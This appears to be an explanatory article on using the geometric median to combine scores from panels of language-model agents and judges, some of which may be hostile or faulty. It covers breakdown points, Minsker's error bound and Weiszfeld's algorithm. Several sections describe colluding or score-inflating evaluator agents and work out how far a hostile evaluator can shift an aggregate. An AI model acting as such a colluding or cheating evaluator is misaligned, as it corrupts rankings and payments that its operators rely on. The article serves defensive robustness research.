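# Geometric-median aggregation for choosing a robust answer from several language-model agents

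## Combining agents' outputs when some agents are adversarial

Geometric-median aggregation combines the outputs of several language-model agents into one result when some of the agents may be faulty or hostile. An agent here is a program that sends prompts to a language model and passes on the replies. The method treats each output as a point in space and returns the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to the given points. As long as most agents are honest, the others can move the median only a limited distance. Statisticians knew the rule long before language models existed, but it has been applied to language models' scores only since about 2025.

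Systems ask several agents the same question because a single model makes errors that its own answer does not reveal. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) lists invented facts, logical inconsistencies and answers that stray from the question. Running several models in parallel gives more chances at a good answer and avoids depending on any one model. The system must then choose among the answers, and most designs divide the work between workers, which are agents that produce candidate answers, and evaluators, or judges, which are agents that score them. In Jo's system, DecentLLMs, workers answer without consulting one another and evaluators score every answer.

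*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues at DGrid AI, 2026) describes an open network in which some computers generate answers and others run small models that score them. An answer's combined score determines what its producer earns, which can give both producers and evaluators a motive to cheat. For example, an evaluator can increase a friend's earnings by inflating the score it gives the friend's answer.

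Panels of evaluators are also used where nobody has a motive to cheat. Developers use language models to grade other models, and when a single model does the grading, its biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for its own style, go uncorrected. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) starts from an earlier remedy, the Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL; Verga et al., 2024), which averages the scores of several smaller, cheaper judges.

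*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents can settle on an answer through discussion, using a deliberately easy task. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, no agent had a stake in the outcome, and the group had 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers. Without hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement (15.8% with Qwen3-8B and 67.4% with Qwen3-14B). The share fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Adding hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones lowered success further, mostly because the groups ran out of rounds. Both models were small, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. If each agent had instead taken the lower middle value of the starting numbers, every run without hostile agents would have ended in valid agreement after one exchange, because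 all the agents received the same numbers.

### Votes, scores and free text

An aggregator is a fixed rule that turns many votes, scores or vectors into one result. The available rules depend on which of these the agents send.

Discrete answers are the simplest case. Each agent gives one label, such as a multiple-choice letter, the final number in an arithmetic problem, or yes or no, and the aggregator returns one label. The usual rule is majority voting, which chooses the answer with the most votes, even if that is fewer than half. The rule can only count votes because labels have no useful geometry. Option B is no nearer to option C than to option D, so a middle label has no meaning.

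Scores have a geometry, so the distance between them can be measured. In the network that Tian and colleagues describe, each evaluator gives an answer one number from 0 to 10. The aggregator combines these into one number, which the system can use to rank answers or pay for them. Other systems ask each evaluator to give an answer a score vector, with one number per criterion. Jo uses five criteria, including factual contradiction and logical inconsistency, each scored from 0 to 20. With score vectors, the aggregator combines the evaluators' vectors into one vector of the same length. Acharya and colleagues define the aim as a small straight-line distance between that vector and a true one that nobody can observe. Ranking answers takes a further step that turns the vector into one number, for instance by adding up the criterion scores.

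Free text is harder to combine because it cannot be averaged like numbers. The aggregator can return one of the texts it received, such as the medoid, which is the text with the smallest total distance to the others. Finding the medoid requires a measure of distance between texts. Alternatively, the aggregator can return a new text that a model writes from the ones received. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a model in this way in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Each agent scores its neighbours' responses, discards a limited number of the worst, and prompts its own model to revise its answer using the rest. The final text therefore depends on that model's judgement as well as on the filter. Evaluators can avoid the difficulty of combining text by converting the texts into scores, so that the aggregator only has to combine numbers.

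### Byzantine agents and honest errors

The term "Byzantine" for hostile participants comes from research on reliable computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". The name has no technical meaning; Lamport later recalled that he wanted a nationality that would not offend any reader.

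"The Byzantine Generals Problem" separates two tasks. All loyal generals must work from the same set of reports, and they must combine those reports by a robust method so that a few traitors cannot impose a bad plan. The communication protocol handles the first task, because a traitor may send different reports to different generals. An aggregator handles the second.

A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including lying and colluding with others. Because the definition covers arbitrary behaviour, a guarantee that holds against Byzantine agents also holds against any particular attack, whatever its motive. Theorists usually also assume that these agents have full knowledge. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, for example, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) let them read the aggregation rule and everyone else's contributions before choosing their own.

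Unlike an adversarial agent, a mistaken agent follows its instructions and reports what its model produced, but the result is wrong. Researchers disagree about how to classify such agents. Jo counts them as honest, assuming that their answers are no more unusual than a known probability distribution would predict. Lee and colleagues count them as "faulty" Byzantine agents and reserve "adversarial" for those that break the protocol, though they note that the other agents cannot tell the two kinds apart. One of their test groups has four strong models, two weak ones and one attacker, so three of the seven agents are Byzantine by their definition but only one is by Jo's. A claim that a system tolerates some number of Byzantine agents therefore means little unless the reader knows whether weak models are included in that number.

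The simplest adversarial case is an evaluator that colludes with a worker. In one of Jo's test runs, eight honest evaluators scored a hostile worker's answer between 0 and 39 out of 100. A ninth evaluator, which Jo had set up to collude with that worker, gave that answer 100 and gave every honest worker 0. Tian and colleagues simulate subtler adversarial evaluators, which add a fixed bonus to every score, subtract a fixed penalty, add random noise, or cheat only occasionally.

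Extreme scores can also arise when no judge is adversarial. Judges usually return their scores in a structured format such as JSON, and a small program called a parser extracts the numbers. When the reply is malformed or the judge refuses to answer, many parsers fill in zeros. Acharya and colleagues measured how often this happened across 13 judge models. The mean rate was 0.59% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, two collections of rated model responses. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of the multilingual samples in HelpSteer 3. Even if the judge's assessment was sensible, the aggregator receives the same scores a saboteur would have sent. Recording missing scores as missing is a simple fix for this fault and needs no robust statistics.

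### What one bad input does to a mean, a median and a vote

For numeric scores the baseline rule is the mean, and for good reason. If the evaluators' errors are independent and centred on the truth, they tend to cancel, and the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to one over the number of evaluators. The trouble starts when one error is large and deliberate. Suppose five evaluators give an answer 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88 points out of 100. The mean and the median are both 84. Now the fifth evaluator sends 0 instead of 88:

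mean = (80 + 82 + 84 + 86 + 0) / 5 = 66.4, while the median of 0, 80, 82, 84, 86 is 82.

The mean has dropped by 17.6 points and the median by 2. The median would still be 82 if the fifth evaluator had sent minus one million.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that no weighted sum that gives every contributor a fixed non-zero weight, including the mean, can withstand even one Byzantine contributor, because that contributor can force the result to any value. To make the mean of n numbers equal a target U, the Byzantine contributor submits n × U minus the sum of the others. In the example, a target of 20 requires 5 × 20 − 332 = −232.

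That number is outside the 0 to 100 scale. If the software rejects such scores, one evaluator among n can move the mean by at most 100/n points. With five evaluators, that is 20 points, which is enough to reorder close candidates but not to set the mean to any value. This limit holds only if the software checks the range, and Acharya and colleagues include parsers that emit off-scale values in their list of failures.

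The median needs no such check, because it always lies between the lowest and highest honest numbers if more than half of the numbers are honest. It gives more protection when the honest evaluators agree closely. In Jo's test run, they gave the winning answer scores from 66 to 100, and the colluding evaluator gave it 0. Adding that zero lowers the mean from 88.75 to 78.9 and the median from 90 to 84. The median changes less than the mean, but its advantage is much smaller than in the invented example because the honest scores near the middle are further apart.

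In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median, the middle value, which has the smallest sum of absolute differences from the other values. For score vectors, it is the point with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to the vectors. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, note that minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the mean instead. Squaring gives more weight to distant points, which an attacker can use to shift the result.

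Majority voting limits an attacker differently, because each agent has only one vote and cannot exaggerate its size. Suppose seven honest agents split five to two in favour of the right answer. If two hostile agents join the losing side, the right answer still wins five to four, but a third produces a tie. The result is protected by the margin, which is the gap in honest votes between the leading answer and its nearest rival. Lamport and colleagues observe that a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. This reasoning suits a choice between attack and retreat, but not an examination question, where one answer is right and the other wrong even if honest agents are narrowly split.

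### Where the idea came from

The geometric median dates to the seventeenth century, when Pierre de Fermat asked for the point with the smallest total distance to three given points and Evangelista Torricelli found it. In 1909 Alfred Weber applied a weighted version of the problem to economics, to find the location for a facility that minimizes transport costs. Statisticians later adopted the point as an estimate of the centre of a cloud of data. Their theory of robust statistics, developed in the 1960s, deals with data in which most observations come from a well-behaved source but a fraction can come from anywhere. Acharya and colleagues apply that model to judges, with the bad fraction representing parser failures, flattery and attacks.

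Large models are trained on many computers at once. Each computer calculates a gradient, a vector that indicates how to adjust the model, and a central server averages the gradients. In 2017, Chen and colleagues considered training on untrusted machines, such as people's own phones, which an outsider can reprogram. A single reprogrammed phone can ruin the average, so their server instead sorts the gradients into batches, takes the mean of each batch, and updates the model using the geometric median of those means. The same year, Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that selects one of the submitted gradients according to its distance from its nearest neighbours.

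Researchers have since applied these tools to language-model agents. Jo's system applied the geometric median to evaluators' score vectors in July 2025, and Acharya and colleagues applied it to panels of judges in June 2026. *RAGSentinel* (2026) applies it to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents it has fetched, and bounds how far poisoned vectors can shift the median when they are fewer than half of the total.

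Panels of language-model agents differ from distributed training in ways that affect how well the theory applies. A training run may involve thousands of machines and thousands of rounds, while a panel of judges has perhaps three to thirteen members, a handful of criteria and one attempt. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, every honest machine estimates the same gradient from the same kind of data, so a vector far from the others is suspect. Language-model agents, however, may hold different evidence. As *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out, an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not, and a rule that discounts outliers will discount that agent too.

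## What the geometric median is and how it is computed

How strongly an outlier affects the result follows from the rule's exact definition. Given vectors x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the geometric median is the point z that minimizes

|z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + … + |z − xₙ|,

where |z − x| is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance: the square root of the summed squared differences on each criterion. Two criteria put the vectors in a plane and Jo's five put them in a five-dimensional space, but the formula is the same. The minimizing point need not be one of the inputs, as Chen and colleagues stress, so the combined scores may be ones that no evaluator gave.

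### The balance condition

If z moves a small step straight towards an input, its distance to that input falls by the length of the step, whether the input is 1 unit away or 1,000. Each input therefore pulls on z with the same strength. The pull is a unit vector, an arrow of length one that points from z to the input. At the minimum no small step can reduce the total, so away from the inputs themselves the pulls must cancel:

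(x₁ − z)/|x₁ − z| + … + (xₙ − z)/|xₙ − z| = 0.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call this principle "one voter, one vote with a unit force". With the mean, each input pulls in proportion to its distance, so a distant input can drag the mean anywhere. An input's pull on the geometric median stays the same if the input moves further from z along the same line. If it moves sideways, the direction of the pull changes, but by less the further away the input is.

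The balance equation fails when z equals an input, because there is no direction from a point to itself. Suppose that m evaluators sent the same vector y. Add up the unit vectors from y to all the other inputs and call the length of the sum r. A small step away from y reduces the total distance to the other inputs by at most r times the step's length and increases the total distance to the m copies by m times the step's length. Moving away from y can therefore reduce the total distance to all inputs only if r is greater than m. Vardi and Zhang, in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth* (2000), prove that y is the geometric median if and only if r ≤ m. They allow m to be any positive number, so the same test works when a system gives some evaluators more weight than others.

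If at least half of the judges send the same vector, that vector passes the test, because the remaining unit vectors cannot add up to a length greater than m. With three judges, any vector sent by two of them is therefore the median. Two unit vectors at an angle θ have a sum of length 2cos(θ/2), which is at most 1 when θ is 120 degrees or more. So when all three judges differ and their vectors form a triangle with an angle of at least 120 degrees, the vector at that corner, which lies roughly between the other two, is the median. Otherwise the median is the point inside the triangle from which the directions to the three vectors are 120 degrees apart.

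### A worked example

Suppose five evaluators score an answer on two criteria, each from 0 to 20. Four are honest and send (14, 15), (16, 15), (15, 16) and (15, 15). The fifth is hostile and sends (0, 0). The mean is (60/5, 61/5) = (12, 12.2), which is lower on both criteria than any honest score.

To test (15, 15), take the unit vectors from it to the other four inputs:

- to (14, 15): (−1, 0)
- to (16, 15): (1, 0)
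- to (15, 16): (0, 1)
- to (0, 0): (−0.707, −0.707)

They add up to (−0.707, 0.293), which has length 0.77. Only one evaluator sent (15, 15), so m is 1. Since 0.77 is less than 1, the geometric median is exactly (15, 15).

If the hostile evaluator sends (−1000, −1000) instead, the mean falls to (−188, −187.8). The geometric median stays at (15, 15) because the direction from there to the hostile vector is the same as before. It would also be (15, 15) without the hostile evaluator, since the three remaining unit vectors add up to (0, 1), whose length is exactly 1.

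A hostile evaluator can do better by choosing another direction. Let it send (15, 20), a plausible-looking vector that inflates the second score. The unit vectors at (15, 15) now add up to (0, 2), so the test fails and the median moves up. At a height t above (15, 15), with t below 1, the vectors (15, 16) and (15, 20) pull up with a combined strength of 2. The vector (15, 15) pulls down with strength 1, and (14, 15) and (16, 15) each contribute a downward pull of t/√(1 + t²). The pulls balance when

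2t/√(1 + t²) = 1, so t = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

The geometric median is (15, 15.58) and the mean is (15, 16.2). Sending 2,000 instead of 20 would move the mean to (15, 412.2) and leave the geometric median unchanged. How far several hostile evaluators working together can move the geometric median depends on their share of the panel.

### Existence, uniqueness and position

A geometric median always exists because the sum of distances is convex and grows without limit as z moves away from the inputs. Convexity also means that any local minimum is a global minimum. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the geometric median is unique unless all the inputs lie on one line.

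When the inputs lie on a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and with an even number of inputs, every point between the middle two minimizes the total distance to the inputs. Two vectors always lie on a line, so a panel of two judges has no unique geometric median, and a program that starts its search at the mean will return the mean.

The geometric median also stays inside the region that the inputs span, because all the pulls on a point outside that region are back towards it. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each criterion separately, can fall outside the region. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with three voters who each give a whole budget to a different item, so their votes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the whole budget unspent, while the geometric median gives each item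 a third. This difference matters for any scores that must add up to a fixed total.

When the evaluators agree closely, the choice between the mean and the geometric median makes little difference. El-Mhamdi and colleagues restate Minsker's result that the distance between the two points is at most the square root of the criteria's summed variances. For the four honest vectors in the example, this bound is 0.83 and the distance is 0.25. Including the hostile vector (0, 0) raises the bound to 8.6 and the distance to 4.1.

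### Weiszfeld's iteration

The mean has a simple formula, but the geometric median of vectors with two or more criteria has none. The unknown point appears inside every square root in the balance equation, and in general no combination of arithmetic and roots can isolate it. Programs therefore approach the answer in steps, usually with a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937. Writing dᵢ for the distance from z to xᵢ, the balance equation becomes

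z = (x₁/d₁ + … + xₙ/dₙ) / (1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ).

The right-hand side is a weighted mean in which each input's weight is one over its distance from z. Because the weights depend on z, the equation does not give z directly, but it can be used to improve an estimate of z. The version Acharya and colleagues use for panels of judges starts at the ordinary mean, computes the weights, moves to the weighted mean, and repeats the last two steps until the estimate moves by less than a set tolerance.

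In the example with the hostile vector (0, 0), the search starts at (12, 12.2). The four honest vectors, in the order listed above, are 3.44, 4.88, 4.84 and 4.10 units away, and the hostile vector is 17.11 units away. Their weights are 0.291, 0.205, 0.207, 0.244 and 0.058. The hostile vector's share of the total weight has already dropped from the 20% it has in the mean to about 6%. The weighted mean is (14.04, 14.33), and later steps continue from there:

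| Step | Estimate | Sum of distances | Distance from (15, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | (12.00, 12.20) | 34.38 | 4.10 |
| 1 | (14.04, 14.33) | 25.89 | 1.17 |
| 2 | (14.48, 14.93) | 24.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | (14.62, 15.02) | 24.39 | 0.38 |
| 4 | (14.73, 15.04) | 24.32 | 0.27 |
| 8 | (14.93, 15.02) | 24.23 | 0.07 |

The first step makes most of the progress. Near the answer, each step leaves about 77% of the remaining distance, which matches the value of 0.77 from the test at (15, 15). The steps converge more slowly when the test value is closer to its limit.

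Acharya and colleagues credit Vardi and Zhang with showing that the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step whenever the inputs are not all on one line. Vardi and Zhang prove that their own version of the method converges but do not establish how fast, and the claimed rate does not hold in borderline cases. For example, with only the four honest vectors, where the test value is exactly 1, the estimate is still about 0.005 away from (15, 15) after 100 steps. That error hardly matters for scores out of 20, and a program can avoid the slow convergence by testing each input first, since a panel has only a few.

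Some programs stop much earlier. *FedSECA* (2024), a paper on training one model across many computers, uses three steps to compute the geometric median in its experiments. In the example above, three steps from the mean would leave an error of 0.38. A panel has no reason to stop this early because its score vectors are so small.

### Division by zero and its repair

If an estimate lands on an input, its distance to that input is zero and the input's weight is infinite. Weiszfeld's method, as Vardi and Zhang define it, then stays at that input even if it is not the geometric median. They recount that Harold Kuhn, who gave the method its first rigorous treatment in 1973, believed that only a countable set of starting points caused the method to get stuck this way. Chandrasekaran and Tamir later found an error in his argument and showed that the set can be much larger.

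With whole-number scores, the first estimate can equal one of the inputs. For example, the vectors (14, 16), (16, 16), (15, 16), (15, 12) and (15, 15) have the mean (15, 15), which is also the fifth vector. The unit vectors from (15, 15) to the other four add up to a vector of length 1.41, so it fails the test for being the geometric median. The geometric median is (15, 15.42).

The common repair is to replace any distance below a small number η with η, so the weight can never exceed 1/η. Both Acharya and colleagues and *FedSECA* do this. It prevents the crash, but the estimate then moves away from a wrong input very slowly. With η at one millionth, the first step in this example takes the estimate only about 1.4 millionths away from (15, 15), and at first each further step multiplies that distance by only about 1.4. If the stopping tolerance is larger than that first step, the program will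 stop at once and return (15, 15), so η should be well above the tolerance.

Using a minimum distance also changes the problem slightly, because it replaces the ordinary distance with the smoothed one defined in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019). The smoothed distance equals the ordinary distance beyond a radius ν. Within that radius it follows a quadratic curve that exceeds the true distance by at most ν/2. In the example with the hostile (0, 0), a radius of 0.001 moves the answer by about 0.0008, far less than any evaluator's error.

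Acharya and colleagues attribute the minimum distance to Vardi and Zhang, but the 2000 paper uses a different repair. When the estimate lands on an input y, Vardi and Zhang compute the weighted mean of the other inputs and move the estimate a fraction 1 − m/r of the way towards it, with m and r as in the test. If r is no greater than m, the estimate stays at y, which is then the geometric median. In the example the fraction is 0.29, and a single step takes the estimate from (15, 15) to (15, 15.15). Vardi and Zhang prove that this version reaches the geometric median from any starting point.

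It still needs a small threshold in practice, because a computed estimate rarely equals an input exactly. R Documentation's *L1median*, the help page for a function in the statistics language R, lists a tolerance for deciding when an estimate counts as being at a data point. According to the page, the function's result currently "depends strongly on the method used", so developers who want comparable results should use the same method as well as the same rule.

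### Why the choice of scales matters

The geometric median depends only on distances, so any change to the scores that keeps distances in proportion changes the result in the same way. Adding two points to every score on one criterion raises the result by two on that criterion, and converting all the criteria from a 0–20 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies the result by five. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that rotating the scores also rotates the result. Rescaling only one criterion does not simply rescale the result on that criterion, because it alters some distances more than others.

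In the earlier example, one evaluator sent (15, 20) and the median was (15, 15.58). Suppose the developer had scored the second criterion on a scale of 0–100 and left the first at 0–20. The five vectors would be (14, 75), (16, 75), (15, 80), (15, 75) and (15, 100). The balance equation has the same solution as before, so the median lies 0.58 above 75. Converted back to the 20-point scale, the median's second score is 15.12 instead of 15.58.

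Stretching the first criterion instead has the opposite effect. The vectors (14, 15) and (16, 15) become (70, 15) and (80, 15), which are so far to the sides that they barely resist an upward move. The honest vector (15, 16) becomes (75, 16) and passes the data-point test with a length of 0.39, so the second score is 16.

The evaluators' opinions are the same in all three cases, but the combined scores total 30.12, 30.58 or 31 on the original scales. A rival answer with a total of 30.8 would win in the first two cases and lose in the third. Distortions smaller than a factor of five can also have an effect. The geometric median of three points evenly spaced around a circle is the centre, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that stretching one axis by about 15% is enough to move the median off the centre.

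The term "affine equivariant" can hide this weakness. Acharya and colleagues apply it to the geometric median, but their statement covers only rotations, reflections and shifts. Statisticians normally use the term for rules whose output also changes with the data under stretching, and Vardi and Zhang say that the geometric median is not one of them. The coordinate-wise median changes with the data when any single criterion is rescaled, but not when the data are rotated. This is arguably the more useful property for score vectors, since developers choose scales freely and seldom have reason to rotate the axes of criteria such as accuracy and clarity.

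Vardi and Zhang suggest removing the dependence by estimating from the data how much the inputs vary in each direction and measuring distance in those units. This is hard with a small panel. With five criteria, at least six score vectors are needed for the vectors to vary in every direction, so three judges are too few. El-Mhamdi and colleagues study a related rule, the skewed geometric median, which stretches the space by a chosen matrix, finds the median there and converts the result back. They use it to reduce the incentive to exaggerate on divisive criteria, but leave open how to find the right matrix in general.

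For a panel of judges, the practical approach is to choose the scales before any scores arrive. Giving every criterion the same range, as Jo does with 0 to 20, removes the most obvious distortion, but it does not make the criteria count equally. If honest evaluators use the whole range on one criterion and stay between 14 and 16 on another, the first will dominate the distances.

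## How many adversarial contributors each aggregator tolerates

In the worked example, one hostile evaluator among five moved the geometric median by 0.58 points. Several colluding evaluators can move it further, and once they make up half of the panel, they can move it anywhere. Statisticians call the share of hostile evaluators at which a rule fails this way its breakdown point.

### The breakdown point

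*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines the breakdown point of a rule for a finite sample of n inputs. It is k/n, where k is the smallest number of inputs an adversary must replace with arbitrary values to be able to move the rule's result arbitrarily far from the original.

For the mean, which a single input can drag anywhere, k is 1 and the breakdown point is 1/n, however large the panel.

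For the geometric median, k is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, so it tolerates up to ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ hostile inputs. Seen from a very distant point, all the honest inputs lie in almost the same direction, so the pulls of h honest inputs add up to almost h. The f hostile inputs can pull the other way with a total strength of at most f. If h is greater than f, the distant point cannot meet the balance condition, and the median must lie closer in. *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (2018) credits this result to Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*.

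A panel of three therefore tolerates one hostile evaluator, a panel of five tolerates two, and a panel of nine tolerates four. A panel of ten also tolerates only four.

Authors define the breakdown point in two ways. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses the largest share of corrupted values that a rule tolerates, which for ten numbers is 0 for the mean and 0.4 for the median. Davies and Gather use the smallest share that makes the rule fail, which is 0.1 for the mean and 0.5 for the median.

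No rule can do better than ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n if its result follows shifts of the data, meaning that adding the same vector to every input adds that vector to the result. Davies and Gather illustrate the reason with six numbers:

1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ.

An adversary could have produced this list from 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 by adding λ to the last three numbers. If the rule tolerates three hostile inputs, its result must lie within a fixed distance B of the result for that original list. But the adversary could also have started with all six numbers higher by λ and lowered the first three by λ. The result would then also have to lie within B of a point λ above the result for the original list. It cannot meet both conditions when λ exceeds 2B, so the rule cannot tolerate three hostile inputs out of six. According to *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and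 U. Gather*, statisticians have known this limit since work by Donoho in 1982.

Rules whose output doesn't move when every answer shifts by the same amount can exceed the limit, but a high breakdown point may then mean little. For example, a rule that always returns 50 has a breakdown point of 1 because it ignores the agents' answers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* about a server that always outputs zero, which is useless even though attackers cannot influence it.

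### Minsker's bound

A result can stay at a finite distance and still be badly wrong. Minsker (2015), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proves how far off it can be. Let r be the honest spread, the radius of a ball around the true vector that holds all the honest inputs, and let a be the hostile share of the panel. If a is below one half, the geometric median lies within C·r of the true vector, where

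C = (1 − a)/√(1 − 2a).

The proof compares pulls. Suppose the median lies at a distance D from the truth, with D greater than r. From there, the ball of honest inputs fills a cone around the direction of the truth, and the angle φ between the cone's axis and its edge satisfies sin φ = r/D. Every honest input therefore pulls towards the truth with a strength of at least cos φ = √(1 − r²/D²). A hostile input can pull the other way with a strength of at most 1. The median can stay where it is only if

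(1 − a)·√(1 − r²/D²) ≤ a,

and solving for D gives D ≤ C·r.

Colluders can reach this limit exactly. Let f of them send the same vector y, at a distance D from the truth. Place the h honest inputs where straight lines from y just touch the ball, spread evenly around it so that their sideways pulls cancel. The unit vectors from y to the honest inputs then add up to a vector of length h·√(1 − r²/D²). By the data-point test, y is the geometric median if and only if this length is no greater than f, the number of copies of y. The largest distance that passes is

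D = h·r/√(h² − f²).

Dividing h and f by the size of the panel turns h/√(h² − f²) into (1 − a)/√(1 − 2a), which is C.

| Panel | Hostile | a | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 1.67 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.47 | 2.07 |

For a fixed share of hostile evaluators, C does not depend on the size of the panel. When honest evaluators outnumber hostile ones by one, C equals h/√n, which grows with the panel and reaches 5.07 for 50 hostile evaluators among 101. So even with a breakdown point near one half, the guarantee is much weaker when 49% of evaluators are hostile than when 20% are.

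A panel of six with two colluders illustrates the worst case. The true vector is (15, 15) and r is 3. Two honest evaluators send (13.5, 17.6), two send (16.5, 17.6), and the colluders send (15, 18.46). The unit vectors from the colluders' point to the honest inputs add up to (0, −2), whose length equals the number of colluders, so the median is the colluders' point. It is 3.46 away from the truth, or 1.15r. The honest evaluators all overrated the second criterion, so their own mean is already 2.6 away, and the colluders added less than one point to that error.

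C is never below 1 because the bound has to allow for honest evaluators who all make the same mistake, which no rule that uses only their scores can correct. When honest errors point in different directions, the median's error is usually smaller than the bound. In the earlier example with (15, 20), all honest inputs lay within 1 of (15, 15), so the bound was 1.03, but the median shifted by only 0.58.

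The bound treats every input outside the ball alike, so r can be chosen to leave out an honest outlier. Suppose two of nine evaluators are hostile, six honest ones are within 3 points of the truth, and the seventh honest one is 10 points away. A ball that holds all seven honest evaluators has r = 10, and with a = 2/9 the bound is 10.4. Counting the honest outlier among the bad inputs raises a to 1/3 but lowers r to 3, and the bound falls to 3.5.

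Nobody can determine r from the submitted scores, because evaluators that share an error agree with each other. Minsker instead assumes that the inputs are independent and that each misses the truth by more than ε with probability at most p. If p < a, the probability that the geometric median of k inputs misses the truth by more than C·ε shrinks exponentially in k. For nine evaluators with p = 0.1, setting a = 7/18 in his formula bounds the probability of an error above 1.3ε at about 7%. Evaluators built on similar models may not have independent errors, so this bound may not apply to them.

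### Does the ranking survive?

Adversarial contributors cannot move scores on a fixed scale arbitrarily far, whichever aggregation rule is used. Davies and Gather note that prior knowledge of the range of possible values can raise the breakdown point to 1. Even the mean has a breakdown point of 1 in this sense once the software checks that scores are within range, so the more useful test for a panel is whether the best answer still ranks first.

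Suppose the system ranks answers by the sum of c criterion scores. An error of length e in the combined vector changes the sum by at most √c·e, which happens when the error is the same on every criterion. Minsker's bound therefore limits the error in each answer's total to √c·C·r. In the worst case the best answer loses that much and its nearest rival gains as much. The best answer is certain to win only if its margin in true totals exceeds

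2·√c·C·r.

If five criteria are each scored from 0 to 20, with r = 3 and a = 0.2, the required margin is 2 × 2.236 × 1.033 × 3 = 13.9 points out of 100. It rises to 18.0 points at a = 0.4 and 27.7 points at a = 7/15.

Without hostile evaluators, C is 1 and the required margin falls only from 13.9 to 13.4 points. Better evaluators, which reduce r, would strengthen this guarantee more than removing the one hostile evaluator.

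A system that needs only totals can more simply add up each evaluator's criterion scores and take the ordinary median of the totals. Each honest total lies within √c·r of the true one, and with an honest majority the median lies between the lowest and highest honest totals. This bound does not include the factor C, so a margin above 13.4 points is enough for any hostile minority. There must therefore be another reason to use the geometric median, such as needing a combined score on each criterion.

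For averaging, the calculation depends on the width of the scale. Let g be the honest margin, here the gap between the honest evaluators' average totals for the best answer and for its rival. The most damaging attackers give the best answer 0 and the rival 100. The honest evaluators contribute (1 − a)·g to the gap between the overall averages and the attackers subtract 100a. The order stays right as long as (1 − a)·g > 100a, or

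a < g/(100 + g).

The average tolerates a hostile share of just under 9.1% when the honest margin is 10 points, just under 20% when it is 25, and just under one third when it is 50. In a panel of nine with one hostile member, the honest margin g must exceed 12.5 points. In Jo's test run, the honest evaluators scored the winning answer at least 49 points above the colluding worker's, so the winning answer would also have beaten the colluding worker's under averaging.

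The two conditions measure the margin differently, because the honest averages can be wrong. We can compare them by allowing each honest average the same error of √c·r as before. With five criteria, r = 3 and one hostile evaluator in five, averaging needs a true margin of 25 + 13.4 = 38.4 points, while the geometric median needs 13.9.

### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median needs no information about the attackers and, like the geometric median, tolerates up to ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ hostile inputs out of n. Minsker notes that when each input is a single number, his bound holds with C = 1 for any hostile share below one half.

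However, the errors on separate criteria can add up. Suppose an answer deserves 12 on each of five criteria. Five honest evaluators each overrate a different criterion by 3 points, and four hostile ones give 20 on everything. Each criterion then has four scores of 20, one of 15 and four of 12, so the coordinate-wise median is 15 on every criterion and the total is 75 instead of 60. The geometric median gives 14.2 on each criterion and a total of 71. Both totals are too high, but the coordinate-wise median's is higher because it includes all five of the honest evaluators' 3-point errors in full.

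The advantage reverses when errors affect single scores instead of whole vectors. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) proves that any rule whose result rotates with the data, including the geometric median, then has a breakdown point of no more than about 1/d. Here d is the number of criteria, and the breakdown point is measured as the share of bad scores within each criterion. The coordinate-wise median is not subject to this limit.

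Parser faults can produce such errors. Suppose five evaluators all score an answer 15 on each of five criteria, but the parser misses a different criterion's score in each reply and records 0. Every vector now contains an error, so there is no clean majority. By symmetry, the geometric median is 12 on every criterion, the same as the mean, and the total falls from 75 to 60. The coordinate-wise median is still 15 on every criterion, because four of the five scores for each criterion are correct.

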